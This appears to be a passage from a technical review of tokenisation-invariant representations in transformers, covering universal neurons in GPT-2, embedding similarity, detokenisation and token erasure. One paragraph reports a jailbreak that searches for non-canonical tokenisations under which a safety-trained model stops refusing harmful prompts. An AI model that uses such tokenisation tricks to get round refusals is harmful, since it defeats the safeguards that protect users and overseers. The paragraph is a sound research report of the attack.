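# Tokenisation-invariant representations in transformer MLP neurons

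## How one word comes to have several tokenisations

A large language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts text into tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, with its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 entries and GPT-5's has 200,019, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. The same word can become one token or several, depending on a space before it, a capital letter or a typing error, and the resulting numbers are unrelated. Models still handle most of these variants, which suggests that they convert them to a common internal form.

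A representation is tokenisation-invariant if it stays the same when only the tokenisation changes. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the smallest unit that might have this property is the MLP neuron, a single hidden unit in one of the network's layers. Such a neuron would activate for a word however the word was split into tokens. Most of the published evidence concerns the weaker claim that the model as a whole recognises the word.

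### From text to tokens

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most tokenisers use. The procedure starts with single bytes (an English letter is one byte), counts every pair of neighbours in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. To encode a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. This output is the canonical tokenisation, and any other token sequence that spells exactly the same text is non-canonical.

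Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Tokens to Words* that this procedure keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. The splits depend on frequency rather than grammar, so "unhappiness" may become "un|h|appiness", where the bar marks the border between two pieces. The canonical form is not always the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, give the example of "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical form, "Hyp|nop|atu|rist", received 0.04% of the probability that the model spread over all tokenisations of the string, while "Hyp|no|patu|rist" received 99.5%. The canonical form received most of the probability for most strings they examined, but it is called canonical only because the tokeniser produces it.

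Each vocabulary entry has its own embedding, a row of numbers learned from that entry's occurrences during training. This setup does not mark two entries as spellings of the same word.

### Where the variants come from

Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " on" in the middle of a sentence and "on" after an opening quotation mark are different tokens. Capitalising the first letter doubles the number of forms to four: " on", " On", "on" and "On". *SPARSEUP* (2026), a work on search engines, gives the same four forms for "Paris". Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, add the two all-capital forms, for a total of six. They checked the 10,000 most frequent English words against cl100k, the GPT-4 tokeniser. It stores 3,784 of them as single tokens, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 in all six forms.

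Because of this duplication, the rarer form of a common word may get as little training as a truly rare string. Land and Meister built tokenisers that mark word boundaries with a separate symbol, so that a whole word no longer needs one entry with a space and another without, and used them to train models of 298 million parameters. These models predicted text slightly better than models with standard tokenisers in English and Russian, but not in Korean. The best English model with byte-pair encoding went from 0.8853 to 0.8768 bits per byte, where lower is better. The symbols also show where in a word a piece stands, so removing duplicates may not explain the whole gain.

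Not every tokeniser treats capitals in this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a model at Anthropic whose tokeniser has a "Caps Lock" token, so the model outputs "DAG" as that token followed by "dag". Capitals also usually carry some information, as "polish" and "Polish" show. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the key words of a text in capitals and the words around them in lower case, and found that every non-reasoning language model they tested shifted attention towards the key words. Capitals often also change the number of tokens a word is split into, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the capitals themselves and how much from the split.

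A space or a capital letter can also change the number of tokens in a word. In some vocabularies " Claire" is one token, but at the start of a text, where it has no space before it, the name becomes "Cl|aire". Land and Meister found 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token in one form and several in the other, such as " together", which becomes "to|gether" without its space. The split form has two tokens for 89% of these words and more for the rest. The two forms of such a word may share no tokens.

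Typos can also change how a word is tokenised. A misspelt word is rarely in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into pieces, which may not resemble those of the correct word. Kaplan and colleagues simulated typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one.

Finally, a researcher can bypass the tokeniser and give the model a chosen split. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split " table" into " ta|ble"; Kaplan and colleagues split "cats" into "ca|ts", and cut other words at random into two to five pieces. An artificial split is the cleanest of these manipulations because it changes only the tokens, whereas a space, a capital or a typo changes the text, and the tokeniser then returns the canonical tokenisation of the new text. The one-token form also serves as a reference for what the model should compute. However, artificially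 split sequences hardly ever occur in training, and words that are naturally split, because they have no token of their own, have no such reference.

### How many tokenisations a word has

Between the *n* characters of a string there are *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap either has a boundary or has none. Every pattern of boundaries is a different way to cut the string, so there are at most

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

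tokenisations, a count that both *Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (2022) and *PBoS* (2020) derive. "table" has four gaps and therefore 16 possible cuts, from the whole word to "t|a|b|l|e". With a leading space it has 32.

The vocabulary allows fewer, because every piece must be an entry. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, offer a toy vocabulary that consists of the 26 letters together with "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The ten letters of "revolution" permit 512 cuts. Under this vocabulary, however, the only choices are whether to join "re", whether to join "ol" and whether to join "ution", which makes eight tokenisations, and the whole word makes nine. For a real vocabulary a program can count step by step. Let N(j) be the number of ways to tokenise the first j characters, with N(0) = 1. Then

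$$N(j)=\sum_{i<j,\;x_{i+1}\ldots x_j\,\in\,V} N(i),$$

where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry that could be the last piece. Geh and colleagues do this with a diagram in which each path from start to end is one tokenisation. For "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 they count 52. That is more than the 32 that six letters permit, so the count presumably includes the space that Llama 2's tokeniser puts in front, which raises the ceiling to 64. For the abstract of their paper the number exceeds 10<sup>267</sup>.

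In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measure how far a tokenisation is from the canonical one by its depth, which is how many more tokens it has. For example, " ta|ble" has depth 1, and " |t|a|b|l|e" has depth 5.

### What happens to the pieces inside the model

The model turns each token into an embedding, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions by adding to the stream at one position a weighted mixture of information from others. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

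An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of that network. If *r* is the stream vector at some position (after a rescaling step), neuron *i* adds to the stream

$$w_{\text{out},i}\cdot \text{act}\left(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot r+b_i\right).$$

The product of the input direction w<sub>in,i</sub> with *r* is a single number that measures how strongly the stream points in that direction. The bias b<sub>i</sub> shifts this number, and the function "act" suppresses most negative values. The result, the neuron's activation, sets how much of the output direction w<sub>out,i</sub> is added to the stream. For example, if "act" replaces negative numbers with zero and the bias is −2, a product of 3 gives an activation of 1, and a product of 1.5 gives an activation of 0. Llama and many other recent models also multiply by the product of *r* with a second input direction, but each neuron still has only one output direction.

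In language models of this kind, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. When the model computes the stream vector at " ta", the next piece, "ble", has no influence yet. The vector may contain a guess from the context, but it would be exactly the same if "lent" followed and the word were "talent". The model can first draw on both pieces at "ble", so within the word, only the last piece's position can represent the whole word. Busigin and Pinter take their measurements there, as does most work on detokenisation, the process by which early layers combine the pieces into one word-level representation. Even at the last piece, the word may be incomplete, since a "t" might still follow and make "tablet".

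### How researchers compare internal states

Cosine similarity measures how closely two stream vectors point the same way. It is their dot product, a · b, divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Busigin and Pinter define canonicity as the cosine similarity between the vector of a split word's last piece and the vector of the same word as one token, both taken from layer 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers. In their paired tests, the vector of a split word had a similarity of about 0.43 to the one-token form of a *different* word that shared one of its pieces, so a score of 0.5 would be poor evidence of a match.

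A linear probe predicts a property, such as "the current word is *table*", from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples. If the probe also succeeds on examples it was not fitted to, the vector contains the information in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

Ablation and activation patching address use. Ablation removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero, and records what gets worse. It can overstate a component's importance, because zero may be a value that the later layers never meet in normal operation. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model, the source, into another, the target. Busigin and Pinter, for instance, copy a vector from a run on " po|or" into a run on " err|or" and look at whether the late layers now hold "poor". They report the share of the gap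 that the patch closes:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{target}}{\text{source}-\text{target}},$$

where each term is the similarity to the one-token form of the source word. Zero means that the copied vector made no difference, and 100% that it was enough to rebuild the word.

### Three grades of invariance

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, give a formal definition. For a string *x* and a vocabulary *V*, the set of all tokenisations is

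$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\{t\in V^{*}:\ \text{decode}(t)=x\},$$

where V* contains every finite token sequence and "decode" turns tokens back into text. A function *f* of the token sequence is tokenisation-invariant if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two members of this set, and the distance between the two values measures the failure. The definition covers " table" and " ta|ble". It does not cover " Claire" and "Claire", which are different strings. To include them one has to take the tokenisations of all the spellings of a word together, and the demand then makes sense only for an *f* that ought to ignore spaces and capitals.

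The meaning of invariance depends on the choice of *f*. If *f* is the activation of one neuron at the last piece, invariance means that the same neuron activates to the same degree. If *f* is the stream vector at the last piece, or its component along some direction that stands for the word, invariance means that the same direction appears. If *f* is the model's output, invariance means that the model behaves the same.

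A neuron can activate equally for two inputs whose directions differ. Its activation depends only on the reading along w<sub>in,i</sub>, which is a single number, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can change in 4,095 independent ways without altering that reading. A neuron that stays inactive for both forms also passes the test, but trivially. Neurons also usually represent more than one thing. Ameisen and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, and attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. A neuron that activates for both " table" and " ta|ble" may therefore be responding to something that the two share with many other words.

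Similar directions do not guarantee the same behaviour either, though this inference fails less badly. Busigin and Pinter found that split words in the top fifth of canonicity scores gave the same top next-token prediction as the one-token form in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. A later layer may respond to the small difference that remains. The split word also adds a position, that of " ta", which later tokens can attend to and which the one-token run does not have. Wolf and colleagues found the same gap in safety training. They trained OLMo-2-7B to respond consistently to harmless prompts under different tokenisations, and the internal vectors of harmful prompts moved most of the way to their canonical counterparts. However, an attack that searches for tokenisations under which the model stops refusing still succeeded at a rate of 0.315, down only from 0.400.

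Similar representations of a word's split and one-token forms do not imply that each neuron responds alike to both. A hypothesised split-token neuron, for example, would activate only for the split form and write a direction like that of the one-token form. The same behaviour can also come from different internal states. Zheng and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance over 20 benchmarks on input with random non-canonical tokenisations, but their further experiments suggest that models process such text as if it were full of misspellings. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two forms alike, and even weaker evidence that any one neuron responds alike to both.

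## Neurons for words that differ only in a space or a capital letter

Invariance should be easiest when each variant of a word is a single token, as " on", "on", " On" and "On" are in OpenAI's GPT-2. The whole word is then present at one position from the start, so a neuron only has to respond to four embeddings instead of one. The main evidence on whether neurons do this comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which mainly addressed a different question.

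### Neurons that recur across models

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether networks that start training from different random numbers learn the same neurons. They compared five versions of GPT2-medium that differ only in the random seed, which sets those starting numbers. Each version has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, or 98,304 in total. The researchers ran all five on 100 million tokens of varied text, then computed the correlation between the activations of each neuron in the first version and those of every neuron in the other four. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A neuron's best match in each of the other versions is the neuron with which it has the highest correlation.

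With so many candidates, some match will look good by chance. Two layers may also hold the same information without storing it in matching neurons. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. Each unit of the rotated layer is a random mixture of the real neurons, so the layer as a whole keeps its information but the individual neurons disappear. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is how much better real neurons match it than these mixtures do:

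$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here *m* runs over the four other versions, ρ is the correlation with real neuron *j*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with mixture *j*. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures, its score is 0.6.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, the level at which the researchers call a neuron universal. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. The share was similar in another small model, Pythia-160M (1.26%), and higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). Universal neurons are inactive for most tokens and strongly active for a few, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

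A universal neuron need not be tokenisation-invariant. For example, a neuron that activates for " on" but not for the other three forms could appear in all five versions.

### How the researchers labelled the neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test marks every token in the text with a yes or a no, for example according to whether it is all in capitals or contains a digit. The score of a test is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once the marks are known:

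$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

In this formula, *v* is the activation, *y* is the mark (1 for yes), β is the fraction of tokens marked yes, and σ² is the variance. The score is 1 if the activation is constant within each group, and 0 if the marks explain none of its variance.

A high score on a test that pools all forms of a word is weak evidence of invariance. Suppose 1% of tokens are some form of "on", and 80% of these are " on". A neuron with an activation of 3 for " on" and 0 for everything else, including the other three forms, still scores 0.80 on the test "any form of *on*", because the common form accounts for most of the variance. Determining whether a neuron responds to the rarer forms requires looking at its activations for each form separately.

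### Unigram neurons and their near-duplicates

The most common family that Gurnee and colleagues found is unigram neurons, each of which activates for one particular word or word part and almost nothing else. They occur mainly in the first two layers. One subclass is alphabet neurons. Each alphabet neuron activates most strongly for a single letter and less strongly for tokens that begin with it. The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. These neurons show that one neuron can group many tokens by a feature of their spelling, which the model had to learn because token numbers don't encode spelling.

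Several neurons in the same model often activate for the same unigram. Gurnee and colleagues compared how these near-duplicates respond to the unigram as a whole word ("an"), at the start of a longer word ("an|agram") and further inside one ("Gig|an|tism"). Some duplicates responded to these in the same way and others did not. The third case is the most informative about spaces, because a piece inside a word has no space in front. The first two often involve the same token, " an", and the model cannot look ahead to see whether "agram" follows, so only the earlier text could make a neuron respond differently. The comparison provides little evidence about capitals.

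It is unclear why a model would need more than one neuron for the same token, but Gurnee and colleagues offer several explanations. Training penalises large weights, which favours spreading a computation over several neurons. Some duplicates may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may compute the same thing with independent errors, so that their average is more accurate. Duplicates may also respond to the same common token but to different rare ones. Very few duplicates had nearly identical weights, which the researchers take as support for the last two explanations. If the last explanation is right, a neuron that seems to detect only "on" may also respond to unrelated things that seldom appear in the test text.

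### The extended embedding

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a token's embedding may not have room for all the information the model needs about the token, and that early neurons add the rest, producing what they call an "extended" embedding. In GPT2-medium an embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the model reuses the embedding table at the end to score possible next tokens, so each vector serves two purposes. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, similarly guesses that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small extends the embedding, and that later layers get the token's identity mostly from this layer's output. Removing the layer ruins the model's performance, which fits his guess, but he describes the evidence as only suggestive.

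Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found similar results in the same family of models. Their paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The study scored each pair of models separately, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above. When the researchers set the universal neurons to zero one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect on the model's predictions. But they did not separate unigram neurons from other kinds, and the first layers also contain universal neurons that track a token's position in the text. They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed little, which is surprising because these make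 up about 95% of the total.

An extended embedding can increase or reduce invariance. A neuron that activates equally for " on" and "On" adds the same direction to the stream for both, which makes the two vectors more alike, while a neuron that activates for only one of them makes the vectors less alike. Since Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds among the duplicates, the first layers of GPT-2 do more than convert variants to a standard form. Early neurons can also distinguish between meanings of a single token. In one small model, several neurons activate for " die", each in a different language.

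### Neurons that promote several spellings

Variants matter again at the end of the network, where the model has to choose one of them as its next token. It scores each vocabulary entry by taking the dot product of the final stream vector with that entry's output vector. A higher score, or logit, means a higher probability. A neuron therefore directly promotes a token if the neuron's output direction has a large dot product with that token's output vector.

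The clearest example is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which promotes " an". In one test, the model gives " an" a probability of 64% after a prompt about picking an apple. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicts " a". Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restores 50% of the original difference between the " an" and " a" logits. Copying the whole MLP layer restores 49%, so the other neurons in the layer add nothing for this prompt. Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was also the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and it was always the top prediction at the highest activations.

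The output direction of this neuron also has large dot products with " An" and "An", and a clearly smaller one with "an". The smaller value makes sense because "an" without a space is usually part of a longer word and rarely the article. A different neuron, 4549 in layer 34, is most closely tied to "an". These neurons seem to group tokens by use more than by spelling. Another neuron in GPT-2 Large, 1921 in layer 28, promotes both " though" and " however", which are spelled very differently.

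The same pattern appears in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. The table gives the tokens with the largest dot products for four neurons in layer 13. Tokens that look identical in the table differ by a leading space.

| Neuron | Tokens with the largest dot products |
|---|---|
| 6 | coming 0.312, Coming 0.268, Coming 0.246, coming 0.228, Up 0.224 |
| 14 | det 0.225, det 0.214, Det 0.205, Det 0.194, DET 0.175 |
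| 15 | for 0.192, for 0.160, For 0.140, For 0.134, FOR 0.129 |
| 0 | hazi 0.080, unders 0.073, Lak 0.070, OK 0.069, igrants 0.068 |

Like most neurons, neuron 0 has no clear link to any token. Neurons with a strong link are more common in later layers. These figures come from the weights alone, so they show what a neuron would promote if it were active, but not when it is active. Even neurons that seem to promote a single word can also promote others. For example, "Up" in the first row suggests that neuron 6 has something to do with the phrase "coming up".

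If a neuron promotes four forms of a word, something else has to select the right one. Gurnee and colleagues found a late neuron in GPT2-medium that could help, because it raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that do not. The evidence on capitals concerns whole MLP layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as putting a word in capitals, and found that a key part of the mechanism was a simple vector addition, usually by the MLP layers. A model can therefore choose a word and its form in separate steps.

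### Are the embeddings already similar?

A simpler explanation for neurons that respond to several variants could be that the variants have almost the same embedding. Any neuron that responded to one variant would then respond to all of them, and the invariance would come from the embeddings rather than the neuron. How much of the invariance this explains depends on how similar the embeddings are.

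*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar the embeddings of such tokens are in small GPT-2-style models trained for the study. Pairs of tokens that differ only in a space, a capital letter or a plural "s" had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4. For comparison, the researchers gave every token in the vocabulary a perfectly interchangeable artificial twin and replaced tokens with their twins at random half the time. The twins' embeddings reached an average similarity of about 0.8. At that level the model treated twins alike, scoring 0.71 on texts written with either one after further training on language tasks with only one twin of each pair. Similarity was higher for frequent tokens, because each embedding starts at random and needs many updates to approach its twin. This suggests that rare variants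 of real words will be less well aligned than common ones.

A similarity of 0.4 is too low for the simple explanation to work on its own. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and a neuron's input direction is the embedding of " on". The neuron's input before the bias is then 1 for " on" and 0.4 for "On". If the bias is −0.5 and the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's activation is 0.5 for " on" and 0 for "On".

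The result changes if the input direction is the sum of all four embeddings. If every pair of forms has similarity *c*, the cosine similarity between this sum and each form is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+3c}{4}}.$$

For *c* = 0.4 this is 0.74, so the same bias gives an activation of 0.24 for all four forms and 0 for an unrelated word. Even if the four embeddings were at right angles (*c* = 0), the neuron's input would be 0.5 for each, and a slightly smaller bias would let it respond to all four. Similar embeddings therefore make an invariant neuron easier to build, but they aren't necessary. They also aren't sufficient, because training still has to give the neuron the right input direction. Another direction can separate the forms just as easily. For example, a neuron whose input direction is the difference between two of the embeddings gets 0.55 for one and −0.55 for the other. This would explain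 how duplicates in the same early layer can differ in their response to the variants.

The weights of Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that neurons use a direction shared by different forms of a word. If neuron 14's output direction were that of one form of "det" plus unrelated noise, and the similarity between forms were 0.4, the other forms' dot products should be roughly 40% of the largest. They are actually 78% to 95%. This check is rough because it ignores differences in the length of the output vectors, and the figure of 0.4 comes from a much smaller model.

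In newer models, the same similarity between two embeddings can mean different things depending on the model. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, examined the embeddings of dozens of open models. In most of the larger ones, the embeddings of unrelated tokens are almost at right angles, while variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" form clusters of nearest neighbours. In a second group, the average similarity between arbitrary tokens ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9 across models, so a similarity of 0.4 between two variants could be no higher than average. Nearly all models in that group use the same embedding table for input and output, as GPT-2 does.

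### A common direction for capitals

The embeddings of a word's variants may also differ in a regular way. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) subtracted the embedding of each lower-case word from that of its capitalised form and averaged the differences over many words. They then added this average to the embedding of a lower-case word and prompted Llama-3-8B to spell out what the resulting vector stands for. For about 6,000 words whose capitalised form has its own token, the model produced the right capitalised word in 80% of cases, and in 89% after the early layers had processed the vector. For 8,400 capitalised words without their own token, the figures were 72% and 85%.

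If capitalisation adds roughly the same vector *o* to every word, a neuron can easily respond the same way to both forms. For a word with embedding *e* and a neuron with input direction w<sub>in</sub>, the neuron's input is w<sub>in</sub> · *e* in lower case and w<sub>in</sub> · *e* + w<sub>in</sub> · *o* with a capital. These are equal for every word if w<sub>in</sub> is at right angles to *o*. Reif and colleagues did not test the leading space in this way, since they counted only tokens with a space as whole words. They found that the regular pattern for grammatical endings is weaker in models with large vocabularies, so results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

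Schäfer and colleagues reached a similar result by training models in which the capitalised and lower-case forms of a token shared one embedding. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.50 to 21.87. Adding one extra vector to mark every capitalised token lowered it to 21.45. Merging forms with different spaces, capitals and plurals all at once raised perplexity from 20.99 to 22.08, and three marker vectors lowered it only to 21.15, so the difference between two forms is partly specific to the word.

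Tokens that differ only in a space can have different meanings. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random pairs of such tokens and found that just 53 had a closely similar meaning in the text. For instance, the token " he" is a pronoun, while "he" may be the end of "breathe". The shifts in attention that Dillitzer and colleagues measured show that capitals also continue to affect processing inside the network. A neuron that responded equally to every form of a word would discard information that the model needs, so it could be useful only alongside other neurons that distinguish the forms.

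## Evidence that a split word ends up as a single word vector

When a word is split into several tokens, no single input embedding represents it, so the model has to build a representation of the whole word. We can look for this representation in the stream vector at the last piece. If that vector represents the whole word, later layers can process " ta|ble" much as they process " table", but if it holds only the last piece and traces of the others, an invariant neuron has no common form to detect.

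### Telling words from non-words

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model's internal vectors distinguish words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokeniser splits into two to four pieces, and made an equal number of non-words by shuffling the pieces among the words. Each piece kept its usual place, so "ing" stayed at the end and position alone could not distinguish the two groups. They then recorded the vector at the last piece in every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and classified each vector as a word or non-word by the labels of the four nearest vectors among the training examples.

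This classifier did little better than chance in the first layers. Its accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same pattern.

A model could produce this result by detecting pieces that often occur together, without representing whole words. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the second-to-last piece of words with three or more pieces. Accuracy reached only 61%, so familiar combinations among the earlier pieces are a poor explanation. However, the last position also has access to one more pair of neighbouring pieces, and the familiarity of that pair could explain some of the difference. The classifier rejected the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepted "quadruropic", errors that fit either explanation. Even if a vector separates words from non-words, it may not identify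 which word it represents.

### Reading the word from its last piece

To test whether the vector identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues took one-token words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five pieces, so a four-letter word could become single letters. They kept the preceding 100 tokens as context and decoded the vector at the last piece with the logit lens. This method usually compares a stream vector with the output vectors of all vocabulary entries to see which next token the model would predict at that layer. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they compared the vector with the input embeddings instead. They counted a split word as retrieved if its own one-token embedding was the closest of all 32,000.

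They ran the same test on words with typos. For example, deleting a letter from "development" gives "develoment", which the tokeniser splits into "de|vel|oment". The test required the vector at "oment" to be closest to the embedding of "development", so the model had to correct the typo as well as join the pieces.

Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so they need another method. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to translate a vector into text. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the embedding of X with the vector from the word's last piece. They counted the word as retrieved if the model then generated all its pieces correctly. The results for Llama 2 follow.

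| Input | Method | Best single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token words, cut at random | Logit lens | over 80%, around layer 15 | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typo | Logit lens | about 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words without their own token | Patchscopes | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

Chance cannot explain the logit-lens figures, because a new random guess from the 32,000 embeddings at every layer would retrieve only about 0.1% of words. Context was not the main cause either, since the rates were only slightly lower without it. But the test only ranks the embeddings by closeness, so the top-ranked one may still be some distance from the vector. Matches become less frequent after layer 15, possibly because the vector starts to represent the next token instead of the current word.

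The Patchscopes figures are harder to interpret. A success shows that one vector contains enough information to reproduce the whole word, even though the model never received such a vector as an input during training. For the remaining 22.6%, the model may have formed no word vector, or it may have formed one that it cannot use in place of an embedding. That inability could also explain why success peaks much earlier than with the logit lens, so the layers in the table are not directly comparable between methods.

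Models also assemble incomplete words in this way. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied Patchscopes to every piece of a word, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. In their example, "L|ay|la", the vector at "ay" decodes as "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" decodes as "Layla" in the fifth. They found such intermediate strings in languages from English to Gujarati, as one would expect if the model joins each piece to those before it.

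### What happens to the pieces

A vector from which the model can regenerate "un|h|appiness" might represent the whole word, or it might just list the three pieces. For artificially split words, the logit lens gives evidence against a list, because the vector at "ts" in "ca|ts" ends up closest to the embedding of "cats", which is not one of the pieces. For words without their own token, the best evidence is in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024).

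The researchers trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a single stream vector. Each layer had five probes, one each for the token at that position, the next token, and the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text, then tested them on the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia and on the last tokens of names such as "Star Wars".

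In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy at the last position fell sharply within roughly the first ten layers, both for the preceding pieces and for the last piece itself. If that position simply collected the pieces, the probes should have kept finding them there. At other tokens, this information faded much more gradually. For names that consist of a single token, the preceding token stayed readable at rates near 100%, so being part of a name does not by itself explain the drop.

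Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a by-product of forming a word-level unit. The meaning of " patrolling" has nothing to do with its pieces, " pat" and "rolling", so once the model has identified the word, it has little further use for the pieces and can replace them with a representation of the word. It seems unlikely that the probes failed because their training data contained too few names, since they should then also have failed on the first and middle tokens of names, where the drop was much smaller.

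The researchers turned the effect into a score for any sequence of *n* tokens, from position *p* to position *q*:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i\in\{-2,-1\}} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

Here δ(t, i) is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position *t* gives to the correct token *i* places away. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if that token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The score is therefore high when the probabilities fall for tokens inside the sequence but not for those before it. The score for " Cal|g|ary" has seven terms, four of which are for tokens inside the word. If those four probabilities fell from 1 to 0 and the other three stayed the same, the score would be 4/7, or about 0.57.

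Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and kept the multi-token segments that occurred more than once. For Llama 2 this produced about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. The sequences included "Mediterranean" and "northernmost", but also "began operations". The method found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, partly because most words did not recur as segments. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many others were longer phrases or fragments of code. Erasure is clear on average, but it does not reliably show whether the model has formed a unit for a particular word.

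"Erasure" must also leave some trace of the pieces that Feucht and colleagues could no longer detect, in a form that a linear probe does not pick up. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformers of this kind, two different token sequences almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero under ordinary random initialisation and training, although deliberate steps such as coarse rounding can create them. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same vector.

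The theorem also limits what tokenisation invariance can mean, because " table" and " ta|ble" are different token sequences, so their final vectors will almost never be exactly equal. The vectors can still be very close, because the theorem sets no minimum distance between them, and a single neuron can respond identically to both sequences.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads later in the network that use the whole-word unit resulting from erasure. A head is one of several parallel components in an attention layer, each with its own pattern of attention. When a model is copying earlier text and the next word is "window|p|ane", some heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Others attend to "ane", the word's last token, where the whole word should be represented.

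To identify this second kind, the researchers used prompts that repeat a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token name. They copied one head's output from just before the name's second occurrence into a run in which the name had not appeared earlier. Some heads raised the probability of the name's *second* piece, which is one step further ahead than token-by-token copying requires. When random tokens replaced the name, the largest such effect was at most a third as large. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages impaired translation and synonym production, but not nonsense copying. Doing the same to the token-copying heads impaired nonsense copying instead. This suggests that the model can pass on a word's meaning from its last piece without copying the pieces one by one.

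### Using the vector as a new token

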